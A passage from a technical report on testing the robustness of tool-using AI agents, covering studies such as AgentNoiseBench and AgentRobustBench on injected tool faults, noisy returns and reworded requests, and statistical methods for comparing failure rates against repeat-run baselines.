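|---|---|---|---|
| Form | `station_id` becomes `stationId` | The agent uses the new name as an argument, and the tool rejects it | Make the same call |
| Form | The fields come in another order | The agent takes the wrong field for the ID (unlikely) | Make the same call |
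| Form | The date becomes "10/06/2026" | The agent asks for October 6 | Make the same call if something settles the date, otherwise check |
| Damage | The text stops after `{"station_id": "44` | The agent sends "44" or invents an ID | Repeat the first call |
| Error | Timeout | The agent invents an ID or gives up | Repeat the first call |
| Error | Rate limit | The agent repeats the first call at once and gets the same error | Wait, then repeat it |
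| Error | Invalid credentials | The agent keeps repeating the first call | Tell the user |
| False content | The ID is "4417", a station in Tampa | The call works but returns Tampa's forecast | Make the call, then check which city the forecast names |

False content is the most dangerous change for the user, because both calls succeed and nothing looks wrong unless the forecast names its city. Changing the form can also lose information, as in the date example, where "10/06/2026" means June 10 in most countries and October 6 in the United States.

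Several of the correct responses need an extra call or a message to the user, so an oracle that accepts only the original two calls would fail an agent that recovered properly.

### Injected faults and changed formats

Rabanser and colleagues tested their 15 models with faults and with changed formats. Most models kept almost all of their original accuracy in both tests. The researchers find it counterintuitive that the models handled technical failures well but did worse with superficial changes of wording.

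The fault test may have been much milder than it sounds. It injects a fault into 20% of calls. Timeouts, server errors, rate limits and network failures make up 90% of the faults, and truncated, malformed or empty returns make up the rest. In the published pseudocode, however, the software that injects the fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. The agent sees a fault only if all three retries fail:

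$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.021$$

That is about 2% of calls. An agent that makes ten calls per task would see a fault in only $1 - 0.979^{10} \approx 19\%$ of tasks. Even if faults ruined half of those tasks, the agent would keep about 90% of its successes and look robust. (The paper's text says that the agent does the retrying, so the actual experiment may have been harder than the pseudocode suggests.)

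The format test on τ-bench changes field names to camel case, 24-hour times to 12-hour times, and status values to capitals. For example, `"scheduled_departure_time_est": "14:00:00"` becomes `"scheduledDepartureTimeEst": "2:00 PM"`. The test also wraps the whole return in an outer layer.

The researchers also rename the arguments in the tool documentation to match, and their software translates the agent's calls back before running them. Copying the name `reservationId` from a return into the next call is therefore correct, unlike copying `stationId` in the Miami example. A service that changes its returns without updating its documentation would be a harder test.

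These results come from the middle of three strength settings. The strongest setting also abbreviates values. In one example, it changes `basic_economy` to `Y`, which airlines normally use for ordinary economy, so this arguably changes the content as well as the form. On GAIA, the format test also alters the user's question, for instance by putting "Paris" in lowercase and adding "Please", so a GAIA score doesn't isolate the effect of changing what tools return.

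Even so, current models plausibly handle ordinary format changes well. The fifteen-perturbation study also found that renaming fields had no clear effect beyond what looked like variation between runs.

### AgentNoiseBench

AgentNoiseBench produced much larger losses. Wang and colleagues annotated logs of real conversations between users and agents, counted the problems, and kept the five types of user noise and five types of tool noise that were both common and harmful. Their example of tool noise starts with a lookup for the passenger who asks how many suitcases a reservation allows. Without noise, the tool returns an economy ticket with one bag.

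| Tool noise | What the lookup returns |
|---|---|
| Execution failure | An error saying that the service is unavailable |
| Incomplete response | The number of bags, but no cabin class or number of paid bags |
| Erroneous output | A first-class ticket with three bags |
| Misleading signal | One bag, plus a note that passengers on similar routes can often bring more for free |
| Redundant information | One bag, plus timestamps and log entries |

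The incomplete response is harmless for this question because it still gives the number of bags. The erroneous response contains no sign that it is false. An agent could discover the error only by checking another source or by repeating the lookup and getting a correct response. The researchers require every task to stay solvable, but an agent that answers "three" has arguably done nothing wrong.

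The researchers tuned the noise against o3, then applied it to 24 models, testing several both with and without step-by-step thinking. They used a quarter of the tasks in τ²-bench and in VitaBench, which covers services such as deliveries, plus 500 search questions. Each model attempted every task four times.

The table gives success rates for five of the models, with o3, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in thinking mode. The averages in the last row are recomputed from all 25 published rows:

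| Model | τ²-bench: clean | Tool noise | User noise | VitaBench: clean | Tool noise | User noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| o3 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
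| Average | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

On the search questions, which had only tool noise, the average fell from 0.36 to 0.29. The paper's headline figure, an average drop of 20.8%, appears to be relative rather than in percentage points.

Ordinary variation between runs can't explain GPT-5.2's results. Its four clean runs on τ²-bench had a standard deviation of 0.04, and its runs with tool noise had one of 0.03. The difference between the two averages therefore has a standard error of

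$$\frac{\sqrt{0.04^2 + 0.03^2}}{\sqrt{4}} = 0.025$$

Both losses have a standard error of 0.025. The loss of 0.20 is eight times that, and the loss of 0.09 from user noise is almost four times.

Wang and colleagues conclude that agents are significantly more sensitive to tool noise than to user noise. They reason that a model can often repair a garbled request from its knowledge of language but can't work out a missing fact about someone's reservation. Their conclusion fits the results on τ²-bench, where agents lost an average of 22 points with tool noise and 7 with user noise. On VitaBench the losses were much closer, at 10 and 8 points, so the gap depends heavily on the tasks.

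They also report that thinking models are less robust than others in most scenarios because they treat noise as meaningful and build elaborate reasoning around it. Their main table doesn't support this well. It includes eight models or close relatives with thinking both on and off. With tool noise on τ²-bench, six of the eight lost a smaller share of their successes when thinking was on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 22% with thinking and 32% without.

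For most models, noise in the middle of a task did more damage than noise at the start or the end. The researchers suggest that agents are more cautious early on and have fewer choices left near the end. Task structure may also matter, since tool results in the middle of a chain of calls often supply the IDs that later calls need.

### Checking the steps as well as the outcome

An agent can reach the right result after making a mistake along the way. For example, it might believe the misleading note, tell the passenger that extra bags are free, and then look up the rules and correct itself. A scorer that checks only the outcome would pass this run.

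Wang and colleagues propose a stricter criterion. A run with steps $s_1, \ldots, s_T$ counts as a success only if

$$I_{task} \times \prod_{i=1}^{T} I_{step}(s_i) = 1$$

$I_{task}$ is 1 if the final outcome is correct. Each $I_{step}(s_i)$ is 1 if the agent's behavior at that step is valid and consistent with the task, and 0 if the noise has caused it to deviate. A run therefore fails if any step is bad, even if the agent recovers.

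This criterion catches lucky successes, but it also penalizes recovery, which is arguably what a test of faulty returns should reward. It is also sensitive to scoring errors. If the scorer wrongly rejects 1% of valid steps, the criterion will fail $1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$ of perfect 20-step runs.

The paper describes its main measure only as the average task success rate, so it is unclear whether the published scores include the check on steps. If they do, part of the loss may come from the check itself, because a clean run contains no noise to mislead the agent.

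### Problems in the detailed results

The results for separate types of noise are unreliable. In the airline tables, each of the 16 models scores within 0.1 points of the same value with ambiguous requests as with misleading returns, which is almost certainly a copying error. In one of the search tables, DeepSeek-V3.1, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and GPT-3.5-turbo have identical scores in every column.

The text is also inconsistent with the tables. According to the text, contradictory requests are the most harmful user noise and ambiguity does only limited damage, but in the retail table, ambiguity lowers every model's score more than contradiction does.

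Execution failures came out as the most harmful tool noise. This is plausible because they leave the agent with no data, but the finding depends on the same detailed results. The errors also make the overall averages somewhat less trustworthy.

### One error after the first call

AgentRobustBench shows execution failures more clearly because it tests one error at a time. When a model makes its first call, the test software returns a fixed error message instead of running the tool. Zhou and colleagues then score the model's next response, and only a correct tool call passes. They run this test on all 199 tasks with each of six error messages.

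Accuracy fell by 29 points on average. The losses for each message, recomputed from the detailed results, are in percentage points:

| Error message | Average loss, 21 models | Loss, o4-mini | Would repeating the call make sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response isn't valid JSON | 14 | 4 | Yes |
| Timeout | 15 | 9 | Yes |
| Server error | 23 | 10 | Yes |
| Response doesn't match the declared format | 30 | 19 | Perhaps |
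| Rate limit exceeded | 43 | 64 | After a wait |
| Credentials invalid or expired | 49 | 61 | No |

Average losses range from 14 to 49 points across error types, and o4-mini's range from 4 to 64. These ranges suggest that Zhou and colleagues are wrong to say that the type of error matters little compared with the choice of model.

The two largest losses come from the errors for which an immediate retry makes the least sense. The rate-limit message cites the provider's per-minute limit, but the agent has no obvious way to wait. With expired credentials, the same call will fail again, so the agent should tell the user, but the scorer counts that response as a failure. Without these two errors, the average loss is 21 points instead of 29, and o4-mini's is 10 instead of 28.

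In the JSON test, the model receives a clear message about the problem instead of the broken text, so the test doesn't show how agents handle damaged data. Corrupted JSON did much more harm in the fifteen-perturbation study, where the agent received the damaged text.

### Wrong calls and giving up

Zhou and colleagues sorted the failures of a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 that other researchers had trained in tool use with the ToolRL method. The model failed 808 of the 1,194 tests that included errors. In 428 of these failures (53%), it made a wrong call. In almost all of the other 380 (47%), it made no call, often telling the user to try again later.

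This split probably overstates the importance of wrong retries. The same model failed 72 of the 199 tasks without any error, so one would expect $6 \times 72 = 432$ failures in these tests even if the errors had no effect. The other 376 failures almost exactly match the number of tests in which the model made no call. The errors may therefore have caused nearly all of the extra failures by making the model give up, while most of the wrong calls came from tasks it would have failed anyway. Matching the failures task by task would show whether this is the case.

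Another version of the model, trained by imitating correct examples rather than by trial and error, almost never tried again after an error. For every type of error, it made a correct call in less than 4% of tasks, compared with 60% on clean inputs.

### Does training on perturbed inputs help?

Zhou and colleagues also trained a new version of the 3-billion-parameter model, ToolRL-DR. They kept ToolRL's training code, which rewards the model for calling the right tool with the right arguments, but replaced the clean training tasks with about 4,000 perturbed ones. These covered the benchmark's 16 changes to requests, documentation and tool lists, and none of the runtime errors. The table shows the loss relative to clean accuracy, in percentage points:

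| Training tasks | Clean accuracy | Loss from misleading metadata | Loss from runtime errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clean | 63.8% | 45.0 | 31.5 |
| Half perturbed | 65.8% | 36.4 | 23.2 |
| All perturbed | 64.3% | 33.1 | 23.1 |

Training on perturbed tasks narrowed both gaps by about a quarter without lowering accuracy on unperturbed tasks. Half as much of this training gave the full benefit on runtime errors.

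Much of the improvement on the metadata tests came from training on the same kinds of change. Training without metadata changes raised accuracy on these tests from 18.8% to 23.0%, while a training set of the same size that included metadata changes raised it to 30.3%.

The improvement on runtime errors is more surprising because the model never saw such errors in training. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to greater persistence, and the counts support this explanation. The number of tests without a call fell from 380 to about 240, while wrong calls rose from 428 to about 462. The model tried again in roughly 140 more tests and succeeded in about 106 of them. Each version was trained only once, so another training run might give a larger or smaller gain.

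Greater persistence would help less in an actual application, where many retries after a rate limit or invalid credentials would fail again. Accuracy rose by 12 points after the first error and by 11 after the second, and together these account for over 40% of the total gain on runtime errors. The researchers suggest that future training should include error messages and reward retries. The reward would need to depend on the type of error, or the agent would learn to keep sending expired credentials instead of asking the user for new ones.

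## Calculating and comparing failure rates

A failure rate means little without a repeat-run baseline, and that baseline varies widely between agents and tasks.

### Why identical inputs give different results

At temperature zero, a model always picks the most probable next token, so identical inputs should give identical outputs. In practice, rounding can make them differ, because computers store numbers with limited precision and the order of additions can change the sum. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 and then another 0.4 gives 100, but adding the two small numbers first gives 101. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of additions. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterward builds on that choice.

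Modrzejewski and Radzikowski saw this effect of batching. When their software processed one question at a time, two runs of 200 questions gave identical answers. When it processed questions in batches, up to 7% of the answers changed in three repeated sets of multiple-choice runs, and 49% changed in one set of table questions.

Agents' results can also vary because the software they operate behaves differently from run to run. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran three small open models at temperature zero, with software that removes the effect of batch size. The models still passed some desktop tasks in one run and failed them in another. OpenCUA, for example, succeeded in 25.9% of its runs but solved only 18.0% of tasks in all three attempts. The remaining variation presumably came from the environment, such as a window that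 loaded a moment later.

### What repeated runs measured

The largest of these studies covers coding agents. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three open models in two harnesses on 500 software tasks, ten times at temperature zero and ten times at a normal temperature, for a total of 60,000 trajectories. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the setup. Temperature zero never reduced the standard deviation, and in some cases increased it.

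In one example at temperature zero, two runs wrote the same first 93 tokens about a class named `Paginator`. One then wrote "Let me search for the Paginator class", searched a single file, and put its fix in the wrong place. The other wrote "Let me check the Django source code", searched the whole directory, and solved the task.

A fairly steady score can hide many such reversals. If a share $d$ of $N$ tasks changes outcome between two identical runs, and the tasks vary independently, the standard deviation of the score is

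$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{d}{2N}}$$

One of the coding agents, DeepSWE-preview, had a standard deviation of 1.5 points in one harness. With 500 tasks, this implies $d = 2 \times 500 \times 0.015^2 \approx 0.22$, so about 22% of the tasks changed outcome between two typical runs, even though the total score changed by only a point or two. The agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, but Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that it would solve 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% in all five.

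Computer-use agents show a similar gap. In Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues' tests, an agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. Some of this variation came from vague instructions. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to state the success criteria explicitly, the share of tasks the agent solved in three out of three runs rose from 45% to 58%. They used the scoring scripts to write these clarifications, so part of the gain may come from telling the agent what the scripts checked.

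The scorer can also add variation. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of tool agents that work with images, reports that the success rate over three full runs had a standard deviation of 1.2 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.7 points for Kimi 2.6. When the model judge scored the same saved trajectories three times, the standard deviations were 0.95 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.79 points for Kimi 2.6. Much of the variation between runs could therefore come from the judge, although three repeats give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation.

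How much results vary between repeated runs depends heavily on the tasks. *MemCode* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about long conversations. Over six runs at temperature zero, its accuracy on 1,540 questions stayed within 0.84 points. In *ContractBench* (2026), a benchmark of 33 agent tasks, eight tasks produced most of the variation and the other 25 hardly varied. The unstable tasks had tight expiry times or rate limits, so a small difference in the agent's strategy could decide the outcome. A tester therefore can't reuse a repeat-run baseline from another study, even one that used the same model.

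In Yagubyan's runs, failure was linked to differences in the choice or order of tools, but not to differences in argument values. Model-task combinations with a stable tool sequence succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 61% for the less stable half. Testers therefore have reason to compare outcomes as well as tool calls.

### A worked example

Suppose a tester has 200 tasks, and the agent passes 180 of them with the original requests. After rewording, 20 of those 180 fail and 6 of the other 20 pass:

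| | Passes reworded | Fails reworded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes clean | 160 | 20 | 180 |
| Fails clean | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 166 | 34 | 200 |

The tester also repeats the original requests. Of the 180 that passed the first time, 10 now fail, and of the 20 that failed, 10 now pass, so the total number of passes is again 180.

Accuracy falls from 90% to 83% after rewording, a net drop of

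$$\frac{20 - 6}{200} = 7 \text{ percentage points}$$

The outcome changed for 26 tasks (13%) when the requests were reworded and for 20 (10%) when the original requests were repeated. This difference of 3 percentage points is weak evidence that rewording affects outcomes, since chance could easily produce it.

The direction of the changes is much better evidence. If rewording has no effect, a task whose outcome changes is equally likely to go from pass to fail or from fail to pass. The repeat fits this pattern, with 10 changes each way, but rewording produced 20 losses and only 6 gains. The probability of a split at least this uneven in either direction is

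$$p = \frac{2}{2^{26}} \sum_{i=0}^{6} \binom{26}{i} \approx 0.009$$

This is the exact form of McNemar's test. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains it with a smaller case, in which one method fixes 8 of another's errors and adds 1 of its own. Both calculations exclude tasks that have the same outcome under the two conditions.

Each number answers a different question:

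| Number | Value | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Net drop | 7 points | How many more tasks fail when users write this way? |
| Changed outcomes | 13%, against a baseline of 10% | How often does a new wording change the result, and how often would it have changed anyway? |
| Failures among tasks that passed clean | 11%, against a baseline of 6% | How often does a task that worked once fail next time? |
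| Paired test | p = 0.009 | Could chance alone explain the imbalance between losses and gains? |

Rewording caused 10 more losses than the repeat (20 instead of 10) and 4 fewer gains (6 instead of 10), which together account for the 14 lost passes. A tester who keeps only the 180 tasks that passed at first will not count the difference in gains, even after subtracting the baseline.

### How precise is the 7-point drop?

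The p-value doesn't show how large the drop would be in another experiment. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) notes that McNemar's test, which it applies to its own results, treats each outcome as fixed and so can't show how much a repeated run would differ. The study therefore also repeated many of its runs.

In the worked example, the standard error of the drop is

$$\frac{\sqrt{26 - 14^2/200}}{200} \approx 2.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

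This gives a 95% interval of about 2 to 12 points. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Most of that uncertainty comes from variation between runs. If results vary as much on the reworded requests as on the originals, the difference between one clean run and one reworded run of these 200 tasks has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$ tasks, or 2.2 percentage points. Running each version five times and averaging would reduce this to 1 point. Repeated runs don't measure how the agent would do on other tasks, so a tester who wants to generalize also needs more tasks.

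Small effects need surprisingly large tests. With one run per version, the number of tasks needed to detect a true drop of $\delta$ is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{7.85\,d}{\delta^2}$$

Here $d$ is the share of tasks whose outcome changes. The constant gives an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the 5% significance level. If 11% of outcomes change, detecting a 2-point drop takes about 2,200 tasks. The 199 tasks in AgentRobustBench are far too few to detect the average paraphrasing loss of 2.1 points in a single model.

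*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives an extreme case from ordinary benchmarks. Two models got different results on 241 questions, but their total scores differed by only one question, and telling them apart would take about 2.4 million questions. The paper also includes a pair of models for which the exact test gave p = 0.054 and a common approximation gave 0.049. A difference that is significant at the 0.05 level under only one version of the test is very weak evidence.

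Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median variation they measured, detecting a 2-point difference between two coding agents takes about nine runs of each agent on a fixed set of tasks. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 36 runs of each, and a 5-point difference takes two.

### Four measures and their distortions

Studies summarize the loss in accuracy in several ways. Let $A_0$ be accuracy before the change and $A_1$ accuracy after it, and let $y_{ij}$ be 1 if the agent passes task $i$ under rewording $j$ and 0 otherwise.

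| Measure | Formula | Value in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | $A_0 - A_1$ | 7 points |
| Relative drop | $(A_0 - A_1)/A_0$ | 7.8% |
| Clamped ratio | $\min(A_1/A_0,\ 1)$ | 0.92 |
| Failure on at least one of $k$ rewordings | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left(1 - \prod_{j=1}^{k} y_{ij}\right)$ | 17% for $k = 1$ |

The same absolute loss is a larger relative drop when clean accuracy is lower. A 7-point loss is a relative drop of 7.8% for an agent that starts at 90% and 35% for one that starts at 20%. In Wang and colleagues' results on VitaBench, tool noise lowered the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking from 0.29 to 0.14, and that of Gemini 2.5 Pro without thinking from 0.49 to 0.34. Both lost 15 points, but their relative drops were 52% and 31%.

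The absolute drop can mislead in the other direction by making a very weak agent look robust, since an agent that passes 10% of tasks can't lose more than 10 points. Reporting $A_0$ and $A_1$ themselves solves both problems, because readers can then calculate whichever measure they need.

The clamped ratio, which Rabanser and colleagues use, would hide a gain such as the 1 point by which MUA-RL-32B improved when Zhou and colleagues added tools to the list. As noted earlier, it also averages below 1 when a change has no effect. If the unclamped ratio varies around 1 with a standard deviation $s$, the expected clamped score is about

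$$1 - \frac{s}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 1 - 0.4s$$

The estimate for GPT-5.2 on τ-bench earlier in this report was a standard deviation of 3.5 runs on a base of 47 passes, so $s \approx 0.074$. An agent with that much variation would score 0.97 on average even if rewording had no effect, so a score of 0.97 isn't evidence of a 3% loss.

Failure on at least one rewording rises with the number of rewordings, as in the earlier example of worst-case testing. An independent 5% chance of failure becomes $1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23\%$ over five rewordings, but the figure would stay at 5% if the same tasks failed under every wording. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, give a real example from factual questions without tools. Among questions that GPT-5 had first answered correctly, it failed on 9.8% when given one paraphrase and on 25.3% when given five. With independent failures, the rate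 for five would have been about 40%. (These rates are not typical of ordinary paraphrases, because the researchers had trained the model that wrote them to cause errors.)

This measure needs its own baseline, because an agent can also fail at least once in $k$ runs of the same wording. The GPT-5 computer-use agent failed at least one of ten identical runs on about 64% of tasks. If a tester had reworded each task ten ways and found the same rate, there would be no sign that wording mattered. The right control for five rewordings is therefore five runs of the original request. If a task passed $c$ of $m$ clean runs, the estimated chance that it passes all of $k$ runs is

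$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{m}{k}$$

Averaging this over tasks and subtracting the result from 1 gives the baseline.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used a control of this kind when they made cosmetic changes to the desktop environment. They compared three runs in the original environment with a set of one run in the original and two in altered versions. The share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved all three times fell significantly, from 61.2% to 55.7%. For Kimi 2.5 it barely changed, from 35.7% to 35.5%. Each set had three runs, so extra chances to fail can't explain Claude's drop.

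### Why studies disagree about which input matters most

Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording separated models more than tool faults or format changes did. AgentRobustBench and AgentNoiseBench found larger losses from changes on the tool side. The three tests differed in almost every respect that affects a failure rate:

| | Rabanser and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
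|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the request | Casual rewording with typos and fragments | Typos, or careful rewording with names fixed | Ambiguity, contradictions and distractions |
| Change on the tool side | Mostly temporary faults, or new field names and formats | Misleading metadata, or an error after the first call | Missing, false or misleading returns, tuned to hurt o3 |
| How often the fault appears | Nominally 20% of calls, but about 2% in the pseudocode | Every task | Rate not specified |
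| Task length | Usually many steps | One call, plus one response after an error | Many turns, except in search questions |
| Chances to recover | Retries, then the rest of the task | One response | The rest of the task |
| Scorer | Final state or answer | Rules for a correct call | Final outcome, possibly with a check on every step |

The injection rate alone can explain much of the disagreement about the effect of faults. If a share $e$ of tasks contains a visible fault, and faults reduce the agent's successes on those tasks by a share $\ell$, the overall relative loss is about $e\ell$.

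In AgentRobustBench, every task in the timeout test has a timeout, so $e = 1$. Accuracy fell by 15 points from an average of 66.3%, so $\ell \approx 0.23$. In the test by Rabanser and colleagues, an agent that makes ten calls would encounter a fault in about 19% of tasks if the pseudocode is accurate. With the same $\ell$, it would lose only $0.19 \times 0.23 \approx 4\%$ of its successes and score 0.96. The two studies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about equally fragile agents. If faults actually occurred in 20% of calls, as the text of the Rabanser paper suggests, then about 89% of ten-call tasks would contain one, and high scores would be evidence that the agents recover well.

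Rewording, by contrast, affected every task in the test by Rabanser and colleagues. They may therefore have compared a change that every agent encountered with a fault that few did.

Severity probably matters more for the contrast with AgentNoiseBench. Both studies used customer-service tasks from the same family of benchmarks, so task type is unlikely to be the main reason. A timeout is a visible error, and a renamed field still contains the right value, but a false return may give no sign that anything is wrong. The smaller losses from user noise in AgentNoiseBench don't show that agents handle rewording well, because that noise isn't paraphrasing.

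Longer tasks make an agent more likely to encounter a fault, but they also give it more time to correct a mistake. In AgentRobustBench, an agent that checked its credentials before repeating the call would fail, although it might complete the task in a longer test.

The studies also differ in emphasis, with Rabanser and colleagues focusing on how much models differ from one another and the other two comparing average losses. A change can lower the average without separating the models if it harms them all equally, or separate them while barely moving the average if it badly harms only a few. This difference in emphasis doesn't fully reconcile the results, because tool-side changes also separated models more in AgentRobustBench. Losses there ranged from 17 to 58 points after runtime errors, but only from about 1 to 5 points for the four kinds of rewording and typos combined.

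To compare the inputs fairly, a tester could take the same long tasks and change either the request or one tool return in each. Both conditions would need the same scorer, a check that the agent saw the change, and an equal chance to recover. Even then, there is no natural way to decide whether a typo in a request is as severe as a tool timeout. The relative importance of the two inputs depends partly on how often each problem occurs in use.

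### What to report with a failure rate

A failure rate is interpretable only if the report also gives:

- the counts of all four outcomes (pass to pass, pass to fail, fail to pass and fail to fail) on the same tasks
- results from repeated clean runs, as many as the perturbed runs and preferably alternating with them, so that an update to a hosted model affects both
- how the tester chose the tasks, and whether tasks that failed the first clean run stayed in the test
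- the correct response to each type of change, and how many changes a person checked
- how often the scorer is wrong on clean and on perturbed outputs, including its variation on saved trajectories if it is a model
- the share of runs in which the agent actually saw the change
- the model version, harness, temperature and number of runs
- the number of comparisons the tester made

Most published tables omit the outcome counts and the clean repeats, so readers have to estimate a floor from other columns, as with the study of fifteen perturbations. Saving the trajectories also helps, since other researchers can then rescore them.

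When many comparisons are made, some will look significant by chance. AgentRobustBench tests 21 models with 22 kinds of change, which gives 462 comparisons. About 23 of these would be significant at the 5% level in a well-calibrated test even if none of the changes had any effect. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* corrects for its ten comparisons with the Bonferroni method, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, in this case lowering it from 0.05 to 0.005. The worked example's p-value of 0.009 would not be significant at that threshold if it were one of ten comparisons.

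### Predicting failures in real use

A well-reported failure rate still describes the tester's mix of changes. To predict failures in use, a company needs to know how often each problem occurs among its own tasks. If problem $j$ affects a share $f_j$ of tasks and lowers accuracy on them by $L_j$, the expected increase in failures is

$$\Delta F \approx \sum_j f_j L_j$$

Suppose 30% of requests have casual wording, which lowers the success rate on those tasks by 2 percentage points, and 1% of tasks run into expired credentials, which lower it by 60. Each problem then adds 0.6 failures per 100 tasks. In a benchmark that applies each problem to every task, expired credentials would add 30 times as many failures as casual wording.

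The company should estimate the frequencies from its logs and measure the losses on a random sample of its own tasks, with the temperature and harness it normally uses. The sum also assumes that problems don't interact, which may be wrong if, for example, a misspelled name leads to an error message that the agent handles badly. Testing a sample of real combinations would show how far off the sum is.

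It also matters whether the same tasks fail every time. If they do, the company can send those tasks to a person. If failures are random, retrying may work, but it is risky for actions such as refunds. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without supervision.

The company can test the prediction by forecasting the next month's failure rate and comparing it with the rate people find when they score a random sample of that month's tasks. A large gap would mean that the frequencies, the scorer or the perturbations don't match real use. The company should repeat the test after any change to the model or the tools.
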